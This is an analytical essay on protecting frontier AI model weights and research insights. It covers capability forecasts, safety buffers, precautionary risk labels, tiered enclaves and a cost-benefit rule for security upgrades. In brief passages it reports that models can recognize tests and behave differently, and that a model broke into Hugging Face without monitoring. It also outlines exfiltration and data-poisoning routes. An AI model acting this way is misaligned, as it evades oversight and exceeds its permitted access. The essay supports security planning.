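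Outside assessors may fill part of the gap. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four organizations access to material such as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, and METR will examine its largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but considers the terms weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they will probably not show whether the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service.

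### Where checkpoint tests fall short

An ability can appear between two tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It adds that a dangerous ability could conceivably emerge over a threefold increase or less. With tests at every fourfold increase, as in Anthropic's former policy, such an ability could be absent at one test and complete at the next. With tests at every doubling, at least one test would fall within a threefold increase, though the score might still be too low to cause concern. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because it can add a lot of skill with little compute, so a schedule based on compute may not require a test.

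A test can also be too easy to be informative. When Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, OpenAI couldn't tell how far the model's abilities exceeded what the test measured. A harder replacement took time to build, and OpenAI had to store Astra's weights in the meantime. Easy tests are useful as an early warning only until every new model passes them. After that, a slightly dangerous model and an extremely dangerous one get the same score, and a developer with no harder test ready can't tell whether to protect the weights against criminals or against a state. Developers should therefore finish the next test before the run begins and include some tasks that no existing model can solve.

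Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which makes any score less reliable.

Even after a perfect test, stronger security takes time to put in place. In the example run, the earliest scheduled test is in month 12.5. If an upgrade from SL2 to SL3 starts right after that test, it will be ready between month 18.5 and month 24.5, well after the run has ended.

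Pausing helps more than one would expect from these dates. While a run is paused, it produces no new, more valuable checkpoints, and nobody needs the old ones on a live network. The developer can delete all but one or two copies, encrypt those, and keep them on disconnected drives until the stronger security is ready. That protects the weights far better than leaving them on the training cluster at SL2. But this works only if the developer stops using the model altogether.

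## How large should the safety margin be?

Forecasts are rough and tests come late, so a developer has to require stronger protection some distance before the point where it expects danger. Companies have built in this margin either by setting a fixed buffer, measured in effective compute, or by applying the stronger protection unless they can rule out the dangerous ability. The sixfold buffer that Anthropic first adopted is too small for a security upgrade that takes twelve months, which would need a buffer of at least 15×, and probably 75× or more.

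### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed to make its tests trip while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of real danger. If everything went to plan, the company would train a model that barely passed the test, then hold it there until the next level of safeguards was ready. What happened after a test tripped depended on the circumstances:

- If the stronger protection already existed, the company would switch it on and continue training.
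- If not, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model turned out to be more than 6× away from danger, the company could write a new test, update its policy and resume.
- If the model really was close, training would stay paused until the protection was in place.
- If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

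Deletion is a drastic remedy, but it is the only one on the list that removes the risk of a later theft completely.

This scheme relied mainly on the promise to pause. Because the company tested after every 4× increase, a model could fall just short of the threshold at one test and be nearly 4× further on at the next. That would leave a margin of only 6 / 4 = 1.5×, enough to finish testing but not to spend months building defenses. Such a margin is acceptable if the company stops training while it builds them. Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer contains a general promise to pause, so a buffer of the same size would now have to cover the time spent building defenses as well.

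### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic removed the 6× figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer." It instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and asked its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

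To design a test that triggers at a sixth of the compute that would make a model dangerous, a developer has to know how scores change with compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it solves half of a set of tasks, and scores follow an S-shaped curve on which doubling the compute raises the score from 10 to 20 percent. A model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute would then solve 11 percent of the tasks, so the trigger should be 11 percent. The right trigger would be 26 percent if the curve were half as steep, and 1.5 percent if it were twice as steep. With 100 tasks, a score of 1.5 percent is hard to distinguish from zero. A developer can measure the steepness properly only with models near the danger point, which it doesn't have yet.

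This is a good reason to distrust the number 6, but a weaker reason to have no number. If the right size is uncertain, a company can publish a range and use the upper end. Without a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether "far enough" means the same distance this year as last year.

### What a buffer has to cover

Suppose a developer starts a security upgrade on the day a test trips and keeps training in the meantime. Its buffer, *B*, has to cover four things, each expressed as a multiple of effective compute:

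*B* = *I* × *g*^(*L*/12) × *E* × *F*

- *I* is the growth that can occur between two tests.
- *g* is the yearly growth in effective compute and *L* is the lead time in months, so *g*^(*L*/12) is the growth while the upgrade is under way.
- *E* is later enhancement of the same weights by better post-training and tools.
- *F* is an allowance for forecast error.

If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, *g* is 15. A buffer of *B* then lasts 12 × ln(*B*) / ln(15) months. A 6× buffer lasts 7.9 months, which is long enough for the fastest upgrade to SL3 but not for one that takes a year. If post-training can add the equivalent of another 5×, only 6 / 5 = 1.2× of the buffer remains, which lasts about 0.8 months.

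The table works in the other direction and gives the buffer that each lead time requires, before any allowance for forecast error.

| Lead time | Growth during the lead time | With 5× enhancement | With 5× enhancement and tests every 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9× | 19× | 77× |
| 12 months | 15× | 75× | 300× |
| 24 months | 225× | 1,125× | 4,500× |

The last column is a worst case because it assumes the model fell just short of triggering the previous test. If the model is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the typical overshoot is about 2×, and a twelve-month lead time requires a margin of roughly 150×.

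Forecast error could add a lot to the margin. The 2025 forecast of when models would reach 90 percent on Cybench was at least ten months too late. At 15× a year, ten months of progress is a factor of nearly 10. That error was unusually large, so a developer might reasonably allow less. An allowance of 2× would cover the specific error of assuming that algorithms will improve 3× over twelve months when they actually improve 6×.

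These results depend on several assumptions, and some of them are generous to the developer:

- The growth rate is 15× a year, the lower of the two estimates given earlier for a developer at the frontier. At 30×, a 6× buffer lasts 6.3 months.
- Enhancement is worth 5×. Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues collected were larger, but a developer whose tests already use the best available post-training has less still to come.
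- Danger depends only on effective compute, and the danger point stays where it is. In practice, a model trained mostly on computer code could become dangerous in cybersecurity with less.
- Growth is smooth. In reality, it comes in large training runs. If the model from the earlier timeline ends with 15 times its predecessor's effective compute, and the predecessor was exactly 6× short of danger, the new model passes the danger point after 40 percent of the run, or 1.6 months. The developer gets more warning only if it applies the buffer to its plan for the run.
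- Work on the upgrade starts immediately and finishes on time.

Some evidence counts against the last assumption. In September 2023, Anthropic reported that it had already started to implement its ASL-3 security measures, and it activated them 20 months later, in May 2025. This is only a rough measure of lead time, because the company changed the measures along the way and had not found a model that needed them sooner. But if an upgrade did take 20 months, growth alone would require a buffer of about 91×.

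A developer that is willing to pause can leave out the growth during the lead time, but it must still allow for the test interval and for enhancement, because a pause doesn't stop thieves from improving weights they have already stolen. Those two factors come to 4 × 5 = 20×, so the original buffer was probably too small even with the promise to pause. Anthropic partly foresaw this in its 2023 policy, which suggested that higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling, or a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training. Testing at every doubling would reduce the requirement to 10×.

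### Protection unless the ability can be ruled out

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model in May 2025, distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test aims to show that a model falls short of a dangerous ability, while a rule-in test aims to show that the model has it. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. A developer that waits for a rule-in result before strengthening security leaves the model under weaker protection while the answer is unclear. Under the reversed burden of proof, the model gets the stronger protection during that time.

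The most informative test of Opus 4 was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, an improvement of 2.53×. Anthropic had judged that an improvement of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable, but it considered this result too close to that limit to rule the danger out. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, an improvement of 1.70×, and stayed under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

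A rough calculation supports both decisions. The card gives a spread of 13 points around the average scores for the control group and for Opus 4. If that is the standard deviation of individual scores and each group had nine people, the standard error of the 2.53× figure is about 0.47. The chance that the true improvement was above 2.8× is then more than one in four. For Sonnet 4, the chance is far below 1 percent.

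By the same arithmetic, a developer that uses groups of nine and wants to be 95 percent sure of staying under 2.8× can rule out danger only if the measured improvement is below about 2.1×. With groups of 36, the limit rises to about 2.4×. The margin under this rule shrinks as the test becomes more precise, so a developer that invests in better tests can avoid some unnecessary protection. However, more participants would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying one out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the tests of Opus 4 supported the decision at all.

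OpenAI used the same approach two months later for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as High in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The test results were mixed. The model correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. But it did no better than earlier models on a virology test, and the experts who tried it found errors that could set back even a user with some experience by months. OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of improvements that each look minor can add up to reach that threshold. A rule that compares each model only with the one before could miss the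 cumulative change. According to Fortune (2025), one member of OpenAI's staff thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Again, the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. OpenAI had not applied the label automatically to earlier models. It placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, even though it predicted that its models would soon cross the threshold, and it also placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High.

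| Model | Evidence that was missing | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | That it could significantly help people with basic training obtain and use a weapon | Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed this threshold in 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | That it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a later model specialized in biology, met the High threshold in tests |
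| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | That it had reached High in cybersecurity | Astra reached Critical about seven months later |

The entry for Mythos Preview comes from *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's report on that model, and the entry for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 comes from OpenAI's system card. The later results suggest that the caution was early rather than misplaced, but they don't settle whether the three original models were dangerous, because the successors were more capable. For Opus 4, the caution was early by at most a year or so, which is about how long an upgrade to SL3 can take.

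The label did not always clearly improve weight security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists measures against theft, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems and a requirement that two people authorize certain actions. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, in explaining the High label for GPT-5.3-Codex, describes training the model to refuse malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a weaker model. Neither measure would hinder someone who had copied the weights. The post *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High security controls in place for that model, and adds that outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

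After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need ASL-3, Anthropic also started preparing ASL-3 protection for its next top model, Claude Opus 4, before it knew whether that model would require it. It wanted to be ready in time and to begin fixing faults in the new measures. It kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the weaker standard was enough.

A developer can apply the same rule to a model it has not yet trained, using a forecast in place of a test. It first has to decide how small the chance of danger must be to count as "ruled out." In the earlier example, a model is dangerous at a score of 75, and the forecast has a standard error of 17 points. If the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of being wrong, it can rule out danger only when the forecast is below 75 − 1.645 × 17, or about 47. If the forecast is higher, the developer needs stronger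 protection before the run. If trial runs reduce the standard error to 10, the cutoff rises to about 59.

### When every new model trips the trigger

A wide margin flags so many models that it doesn't help a security team decide which ones need more protection. At a growth rate of 15× a year, a 75× buffer is equivalent to 19 months of progress, so every frontier model from about a year and a half before the danger point onward would trip the trigger.

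This has already happened to some extent in biology. OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, and by GPT-5.3-Codex it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. Tests that every model passes make the problem worse. Anthropic considered one virology test saturated in May 2025 because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company had cleared for ASL-2, had beaten the human experts.

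Precautionary labels also make it unclear what a company knows. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, while the company's announcement said it lacked definitive evidence. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The difference matters if other duties depend on the label. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to define the next safety level before training a model that reached ASL-3, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by stating that a precautionary label triggers the same duties as a confirmed one, including preparation for the next level.

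The usual defense of wide margins is that a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. A more direct reply to the complaint about constant alarms is that if every new model needs the stronger protection, the developer should make it permanent and stop deciding model by model. Anthropic has largely done so. Its July 2026 policy commits it to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, and the option of returning to ASL-2 has become mostly theoretical.

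This reply is convincing for SL3, which most frontier models will soon need anyway. It is less convincing for SL4 and SL5, where permanent protection would mean special hardware and buildings for models that might not warrant them. At those levels, a developer still needs a trigger that distinguishes between models, but it can use one margin for starting to build a security measure and a smaller one for activating it. For a measure that takes 24 months to build, the 1,125× buffer in the table corresponds to 31 months of progress, so the developer would start building if it could not rule out reaching the danger point within 31 months. If it could activate the finished measure within six months, it could wait to decide on activation until the danger point was 19×, or about 13 months, away.

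## Can security be set for one training run, or only for a whole organization?

A developer can give a single training run its own encryption keys, access list and isolated computers. Most other protections, such as vetted staff and a secure network, cover every model the developer has, so they need to be strong enough for its most dangerous one. The developer therefore has to forecast its whole program of models as well as the next run. It can save money and effort by reserving a stricter security tier for its most capable models, but only if it knows in advance which models belong there.

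### What each kind of control covers

The 262 controls in RAND's SL3 report come from a US government catalog that groups controls into families, such as personnel security and access control. The SL5 Standard uses the same catalog and explains what each control applies to. The table sorts the main kinds of controls by how much of a company they cover. Most of the examples come from the SL5 Standard.

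| Kind of control | Example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Every position has one of five sensitivity levels, which set how closely the company checks the person | The whole company |
| Monitoring of insiders | Security, legal and human-resources staff combine warning signs about employees | The whole company |
| Suppliers | Main contractors pass security terms on to subcontractors | The whole company |
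| Identity system | One service checks every employee's login | Usually the whole company |
| Buildings | Every entrance to a protected area has two interlocking doors | Every model in the building |
| Network | The network has no outside connections | Every model on the network |
| Isolated cluster | Only tested and signed code can run near the weights | The models in that cluster |
| Access rules | Two people must approve a sensitive operation on the weights | As little as one model |
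| Encryption | Each set of weights has its own key | As little as one model |

In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, about 26 of the 43 controls apply to staff, suppliers, buildings, incoming data or the whole network. The other 17 or so apply to isolated clusters for the most sensitive weights, or to the chips inside them. A few could go in either group. The draft includes only measures with long lead times, so a full list of SL3 controls may have a larger share of software settings that a company can choose for each model.

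Few controls in the smaller group are specific to one run. An isolated cluster can hold several models, and a chip's security features protect whichever model is running on it.

A company can decide how widely some controls apply. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, which reproduces part of the control catalog of the US program for approving cloud services, allows an access policy to cover the whole organization, one business process or a single system. RAND lists encryption and role-based access among the controls on the weights themselves, and a developer could set both separately for each model.

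Security controls for a single training run still depend on the controls shared across the organization. A separate access list gives little protection if an intruder can take over the identity system that enforces it. Encryption doesn't fully protect weights in use, because the chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them.

### How an attack on one project reaches another

Employees often move between projects, so Thiergart and colleagues propose vetting them again when they move to a role with a higher sensitivity level. Otherwise, an engineer hired to work on a harmless product could end up handling dangerous weights after only a basic background check. They also propose repeating the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. System administrators need the same scrutiny even if they never join a project, because they may be able to access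 every project's machines.

A developer also usually trains its next model on many of the same machines. An attacker who has altered the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, can disable other protections no matter how carefully the developer sets up the new run.

An intruder who gets in during a harmless run can also wait for a dangerous one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research knowledge, repeats RAND's estimates of the effort behind different attacks. SL3 is meant to stop groups such as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. SL4 is meant to stop groups more like 100 people who spend a year and up to $10 million. The larger group could break in during month 5 of the earlier timeline and still be there when the run ends in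 month 16.

An intruder doesn't need to know which model will be valuable. They can collect passwords, learn where the company keeps its weights, and watch for a more capable model. Setting up a new cluster won't necessarily keep them out if they have the login of an administrator with access to it.

One solution is to complete the shared upgrade early. The developer has to decide far enough before the run to cover both the time the upgrade takes and the time an intruder might wait. If each is a year and the run starts a year from now, the deadline passed a year ago. A more practical solution is to assume that someone has already broken in. Before the run, the developer can rebuild the cluster from clean machines, replace the passwords and keys, and search for signs of an intruder.

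After training, the developer also copies the model's weights to the machines that serve customers, which may be in a partner's data center, and researchers may make further copies for experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list less secure copies and vendors with access to information among the routes an attacker can use. If a developer trains a model at SL4 and then sends the weights to a partner at SL2, a thief only has to defeat the partner's SL2 protections.

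### Research knowledge

An algorithmic insight is a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training method or a better way to clean data. Staff can store weights on a few secured servers, but an insight may be in code, documents, messages and people's memories all at once. Someone can reveal a simple insight in a short conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts to identify 44 ways of stealing insights. Most of them also apply to weights, but six are new:

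- learning insights from former employees
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the company
- surveillance from inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

Most of these methods work much the same way whichever model the company is training. The experts also judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because of human error and weak procedures, so a special cluster for one run would do little to stop them. The ratings are expert judgments rather than measurements of real break-ins, and the report says its list is incomplete.

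An insight can also stay useful long after the run that produced it. A thief who steals weights immediately has one working model, but a stolen training method could improve every model the thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. Someone who stole this method before it was published could have made any language model they trained much more useful. Researchers may develop such a method during harmless runs, so security that starts with the first dangerous run can come too late to protect it.

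A company doesn't have to protect weights and insights equally. In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a developer chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Also, a training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting insights against the most capable states may require years of preparation and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

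This split makes sense if the likely thieves are criminals, who could sell a working model but probably couldn't train one. It is riskier if the likely thief is a state with large data centers. That state could use the stolen methods to build a similar model, though later and at much greater cost than if it had copied the weights. SL4 protection for the weights would then mainly delay the state.

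### Planning for the whole program

A company's shared controls have to meet the highest level that any of its models needs. An upgrade takes *L* months, so the company has to base today's decision on the most capable model it expects to have *L* months from now. Older models also count toward this requirement until the company deletes them or nobody would want to steal them.

The table shows a hypothetical program for a developer now at SL2. It assumes that the hardware for SL4 takes 24 months, regardless of how much of SL3 the developer has completed.

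| Planned model | Training starts | Level it needs | Time to get ready | Latest month to begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small assistant | Month 3 | SL2 | None | Already in place |
| 400-billion-parameter model | Month 12 | SL3 | 12 months | Month 0 |
| Its successor | Month 24 | SL4 | 24 months | Month 0 |

A developer that plans one run at a time would start the move to SL3 now and have it ready by month 12. If it considered the successor only then and ordered the SL4 hardware, the hardware would be ready in month 36, a year after the successor's training had begun. A developer that plans for the whole program would order the SL4 hardware now. RAND made a similar point in 2024, warning that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would require investments to start immediately.

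Planning for several runs also changes the odds. Suppose a company plans three runs and estimates that they have a 7, 7 and 23 percent chance of needing a higher level than it has. If the three estimates are independent, the chance that at least one run will need it is

1 − 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.77 = 33 percent.

In practice, the same forecasting method may underestimate all three models, so the errors probably aren't independent. The chance would then be between 23 and 33 percent. A company that would prepare for a 30 percent chance but not for a 23 percent one could reject the upgrade three times, even though the program as a whole may justify it.

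A forecast for a model two years away will be rough. But for the shared controls, the developer only has to forecast its most capable model at each date, so the trend forecasts described earlier may be enough.

### Tiers within one company

If a company applied its highest level of protection to everything, it would slow down a lot of harmless work. The SL5 Standard avoids some of this by dividing the most secure part of a company into two layers. The outer layer is a network with no outside connections, which the company uses to develop, train and internally deploy models. The inner layer consists of the isolated enclaves mentioned earlier, which hold covered models, meaning models that need SL5 under the company's own capability thresholds.

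Anything that needs direct access to a covered model's weights has to run inside an enclave. This includes training, inference and research into how the model works internally. Staff cannot write and run code interactively there, because every program must first pass tests and receive a digital signature. Lower-risk models stay in the outer layer, where researchers can run code that hasn't been through the full review, but only in confined environments. A covered model could plan an experiment inside the enclave, and less capable models in the outer layer could carry it out.

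The enclave also has a physical limit on how fast data can leave, and a developer can adjust it to the size of a particular model. At two bytes per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model's weights take up 800 gigabytes. With a hypothetical limit of 10 kilobytes a second, removing them would take about two and a half years, while the model could still output about 2,000 tokens of text a second. The same limit would protect smaller models much less, since the weights of a 20-billion-parameter model could be removed in about 46 days. A thief inside the system could also compress the large model to half a byte per parameter and remove it in under eight months.

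Thiergart and colleagues have not settled on specific limits, and they require other controls when the weights are not much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Still, a hardware limit is one of the better arguments for tiers, because it works even if an intruder has defeated the company's other defenses. An insider could get around it by carrying a storage drive out of the building, so it doesn't replace vetting or physical security.

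RAND's design for SL5 inference data centers would separate the top tier further, with purpose-built facilities and links that carry data in only one direction. RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Their fixed software and limited connections would make them poorly suited to most other work.

OpenAI used a less drastic form of tiering in August 2026. It applied its strictest controls to its Astra model and other cyber-related work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A separate monitoring rule covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. OpenAI therefore sorted its work by both the model's capability and what the model was doing. This can catch a risky experiment with a weaker model, which a rule based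 only on capability might miss.

Tiers can save a company a lot of compute, money and time. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the inference compute it covered. If the most dangerous models accounted for a quarter of a company's inference, monitoring only those models would add about 5 percent to the total instead of 20. Help Net Security reports that the stricter requirements for research environments had caused significant costs and delays. Limiting such requirements to the models that need them can let a company's other research continue at normal speed.

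At SL5, though, even the lower tier has strict requirements. Lower-risk models on the protected network are still inside secure buildings, and anyone who enters without an escort needs the highest level of vetting. That network has no outside connections, so a service for the general public would have to run elsewhere. The SL5 Standard therefore makes work easier for some projects within a highly secure organization, but a company cannot reach SL5 by adding an enclave to an ordinary office network.

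### What tiers leave exposed

A boundary around the weights doesn't contain everything an attacker might want. A covered model's answers have to leave the enclave to be useful, and an attacker who collects enough of them could train another model on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a company's own AI tools can reveal information to the wrong people. For example, a coding assistant with access to many projects might reveal a secret training method to an employee who isn't supposed to know it.

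Shared services can also connect the tiers. In its August changes, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced employees' standing privileges, the access rights they have even when they don't need them. These measures aren't specific to one model, but without them an attacker might be able to get from an ordinary project to the protected one.

A developer also has to assign a model to a tier before testing it, so a model that turns out stronger than expected may be in too low a tier. OpenAI extended its monitoring rule to all of Astra's tool use only after the August warning described earlier. The model that broke into Hugging Face had lacked such monitoring because its capabilities had been underestimated.

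To move an underestimated model to a higher tier, the developer has to find and delete every copy outside the enclave and vet everyone who will keep working on the model. This can't undo an earlier theft. Moving a model to a lower tier is much easier, because its weights have already had stronger protection than they needed.

This is a good reason to start a model in the higher tier when its security needs are uncertain, but the developer needs enough chips there. The 400-billion-parameter run would need about 11,000 A100 chips for four months. If the developer had built an enclave for only 2,000, the run would take almost two years. The developer would have to accept that delay, train a smaller model, or leave the run in the lower tier. Before deciding how large to build the enclave, it therefore has to forecast how much of its training will need the highest protection.

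## Is it worse to secure a model too little or too much?

Securing a dangerous model too little is usually worse than securing it too much, because theft is irreversible and the loss could be many times the cost of preventing it. That doesn't justify the strongest protection for every model, since a developer pays for security in every case but the loss occurs only if the model turns out to be dangerous and someone steals it.

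### Comparing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the chance that the finished model is dangerous, *t* the chance that someone steals it under current security, and *L* the loss if a dangerous model is stolen. Without an upgrade, the expected loss is *p* × *t* × *L*. An upgrade that costs *C* and lowers the chance of theft to *t*′ brings the total to *p* × *t*′ × *L* + *C*. The upgrade therefore pays when

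*p* × (*t* − *t*′) × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by (*t* − *t*′) × *L* gives the break-even chance of danger, *C* / ((*t* − *t*′) × *L*).

In a hypothetical example, a security upgrade costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, from 30 to 10 percent. If the theft of a dangerous model would cause a loss of $100 billion, the upgrade pays when the chance that the model turns out to be dangerous is above 1 / (0.2 × 100), or 5 percent. If the loss would be $10 billion, the upgrade pays only when that chance is above 50 percent.

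Doubling the loss has the same effect on the answer as doubling the cut in theft risk or halving the cost. But a developer can estimate some of these inputs much better than others. The table changes one input at a time from a baseline of a $1 billion cost, a 20-point cut in theft risk and a $100 billion loss.

| Input | Range | Break-even chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the upgrade | $0.5 billion to $2 billion | 2.5% to 10% |
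| Cut in the chance of theft | 40 points to 10 points | 2.5% to 10% |
| Loss from a theft | $1 trillion to $10 billion | 0.5% to 50% |

The answer depends mostly on the size of the loss, because its plausible range is so wide. That wide range also limits how much a better capability forecast can help. In the earlier forecasting example, the chance of crossing the danger line was 7 or 23 percent, depending on the forecast's error. That difference changes the decision only if the loss is between about $22 billion and $71 billion. The upgrade isn't worth buying at either probability if the loss is below that range, and it is worth buying at both if the loss is above it.

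The answer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a break-in. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. In the invented example, a company that bore a tenth of the $100 billion loss would upgrade only if the chance of danger were at least 50 percent, while society as a whole would want the upgrade at 5 percent. A company that bore a hundredth wouldn't upgrade even if a perfect forecast showed that the model would be dangerous.

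Theft of a harmless model can also hurt the company. If any theft cost it $1 billion in lost business, the upgrade would save an average of $0.2 billion whether or not the model was dangerous, and the break-even chance would fall from 5 to 4 percent.

When several security levels are available, a developer should apply the rule to each step separately. Suppose SL3 costs $0.3 billion and cuts the chance of theft by 15 percentage points, and SL4 costs another $2 billion and cuts it by another 10. If the theft of a dangerous model would cause a $100 billion loss, SL3 is worth its cost when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 percent, and the further step to SL4 is worth its cost above 20 percent. A developer that compared SL4 only with its current security would calculate a break-even chance of about 9 percent. At a 12 percent chance of danger, it would therefore choose SL4, although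 stopping at SL3 would leave it $0.8 billion better off on average.

### What a theft could cost

The theft of a model's weights can't be undone, and whoever has the stolen copy can remove its safeguards. The harm depends on who has it. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people considering work on the problem, describes several outcomes to avoid. A terrorist could use a model without safeguards to make a biological weapon. A state or company with plenty of computing power could use a stolen model to build a more powerful one and lose control of it. A hostile government could use the weights for surveillance and military power, and make its rule permanent.

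None of these has a reliable price. The $100 billion in the example could come from a 1 percent chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If that chance is 0.1 percent instead, the expected loss falls to $10 billion and the break-even chance of danger rises from 5 to 50 percent. No one can tell from the available evidence which figure is closer, but a developer can at least say which it used, so that others can challenge it.

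A rival that steals weights mainly gains time. The computing for the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier examples would cost only about $25 million, a small sum for a large company or a state. The gain is much bigger if the model can do AI research, because the thief can use it to develop the next one. Thiergart and colleagues describe a developer close to fully automating its research as a primary use case for SL5. They expect such a developer to get a growing share of a model's value from its own research and less from selling access.

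The rule also leaves out sabotage. An intruder who can reach the weights may be able to alter them, and many of the controls that protect against theft also protect against sabotage. Counting this benefit would lower the break-even chance somewhat.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

One argument against strict security is that a thief could wait a few months and download an equally capable open-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index. If that estimate is right, preventing a theft may delay the spread of an ability by only four months.

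Four months is probably too short an estimate of a thief's advantage, which depends on how long open models will take to reach closed models' current scores. The four-month figure is how long ago closed models had the scores that open ones have now. If open models gain 14 to 15 points a year, as the frontier has, they would need six to seven months to cover the 8-point gap. Epoch AI compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are also uncertain, with Epoch AI giving ranges of about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model of that April, and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

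Open models may lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow cyber tasks, but was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyber work at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, AISI had also seen some of its largest jumps in cyber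 ability, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer can't tell from a lag measured on older models how long open models will take to catch up with a jump like that.

These estimates also compare models that companies have released, but a thief can take a checkpoint months before release. The table shows how this affects the decision if a stolen model causes $5 billion of harm for each month that nobody can download an equally capable one. The upgrade still costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points.

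| How long the thief has an advantage | Loss | Break-even chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $20 billion | 25% |
| 7 months | $35 billion | 14% |
| 10 months (stolen 3 months before release) | $50 billion | 10% |

The argument from falling value is strongest for harm that builds up month by month, such as ordinary cybercrime. It also works well for older models. According to Epoch AI, by October 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Stealing an older closed model that could do the same would give attackers little they didn't already have.

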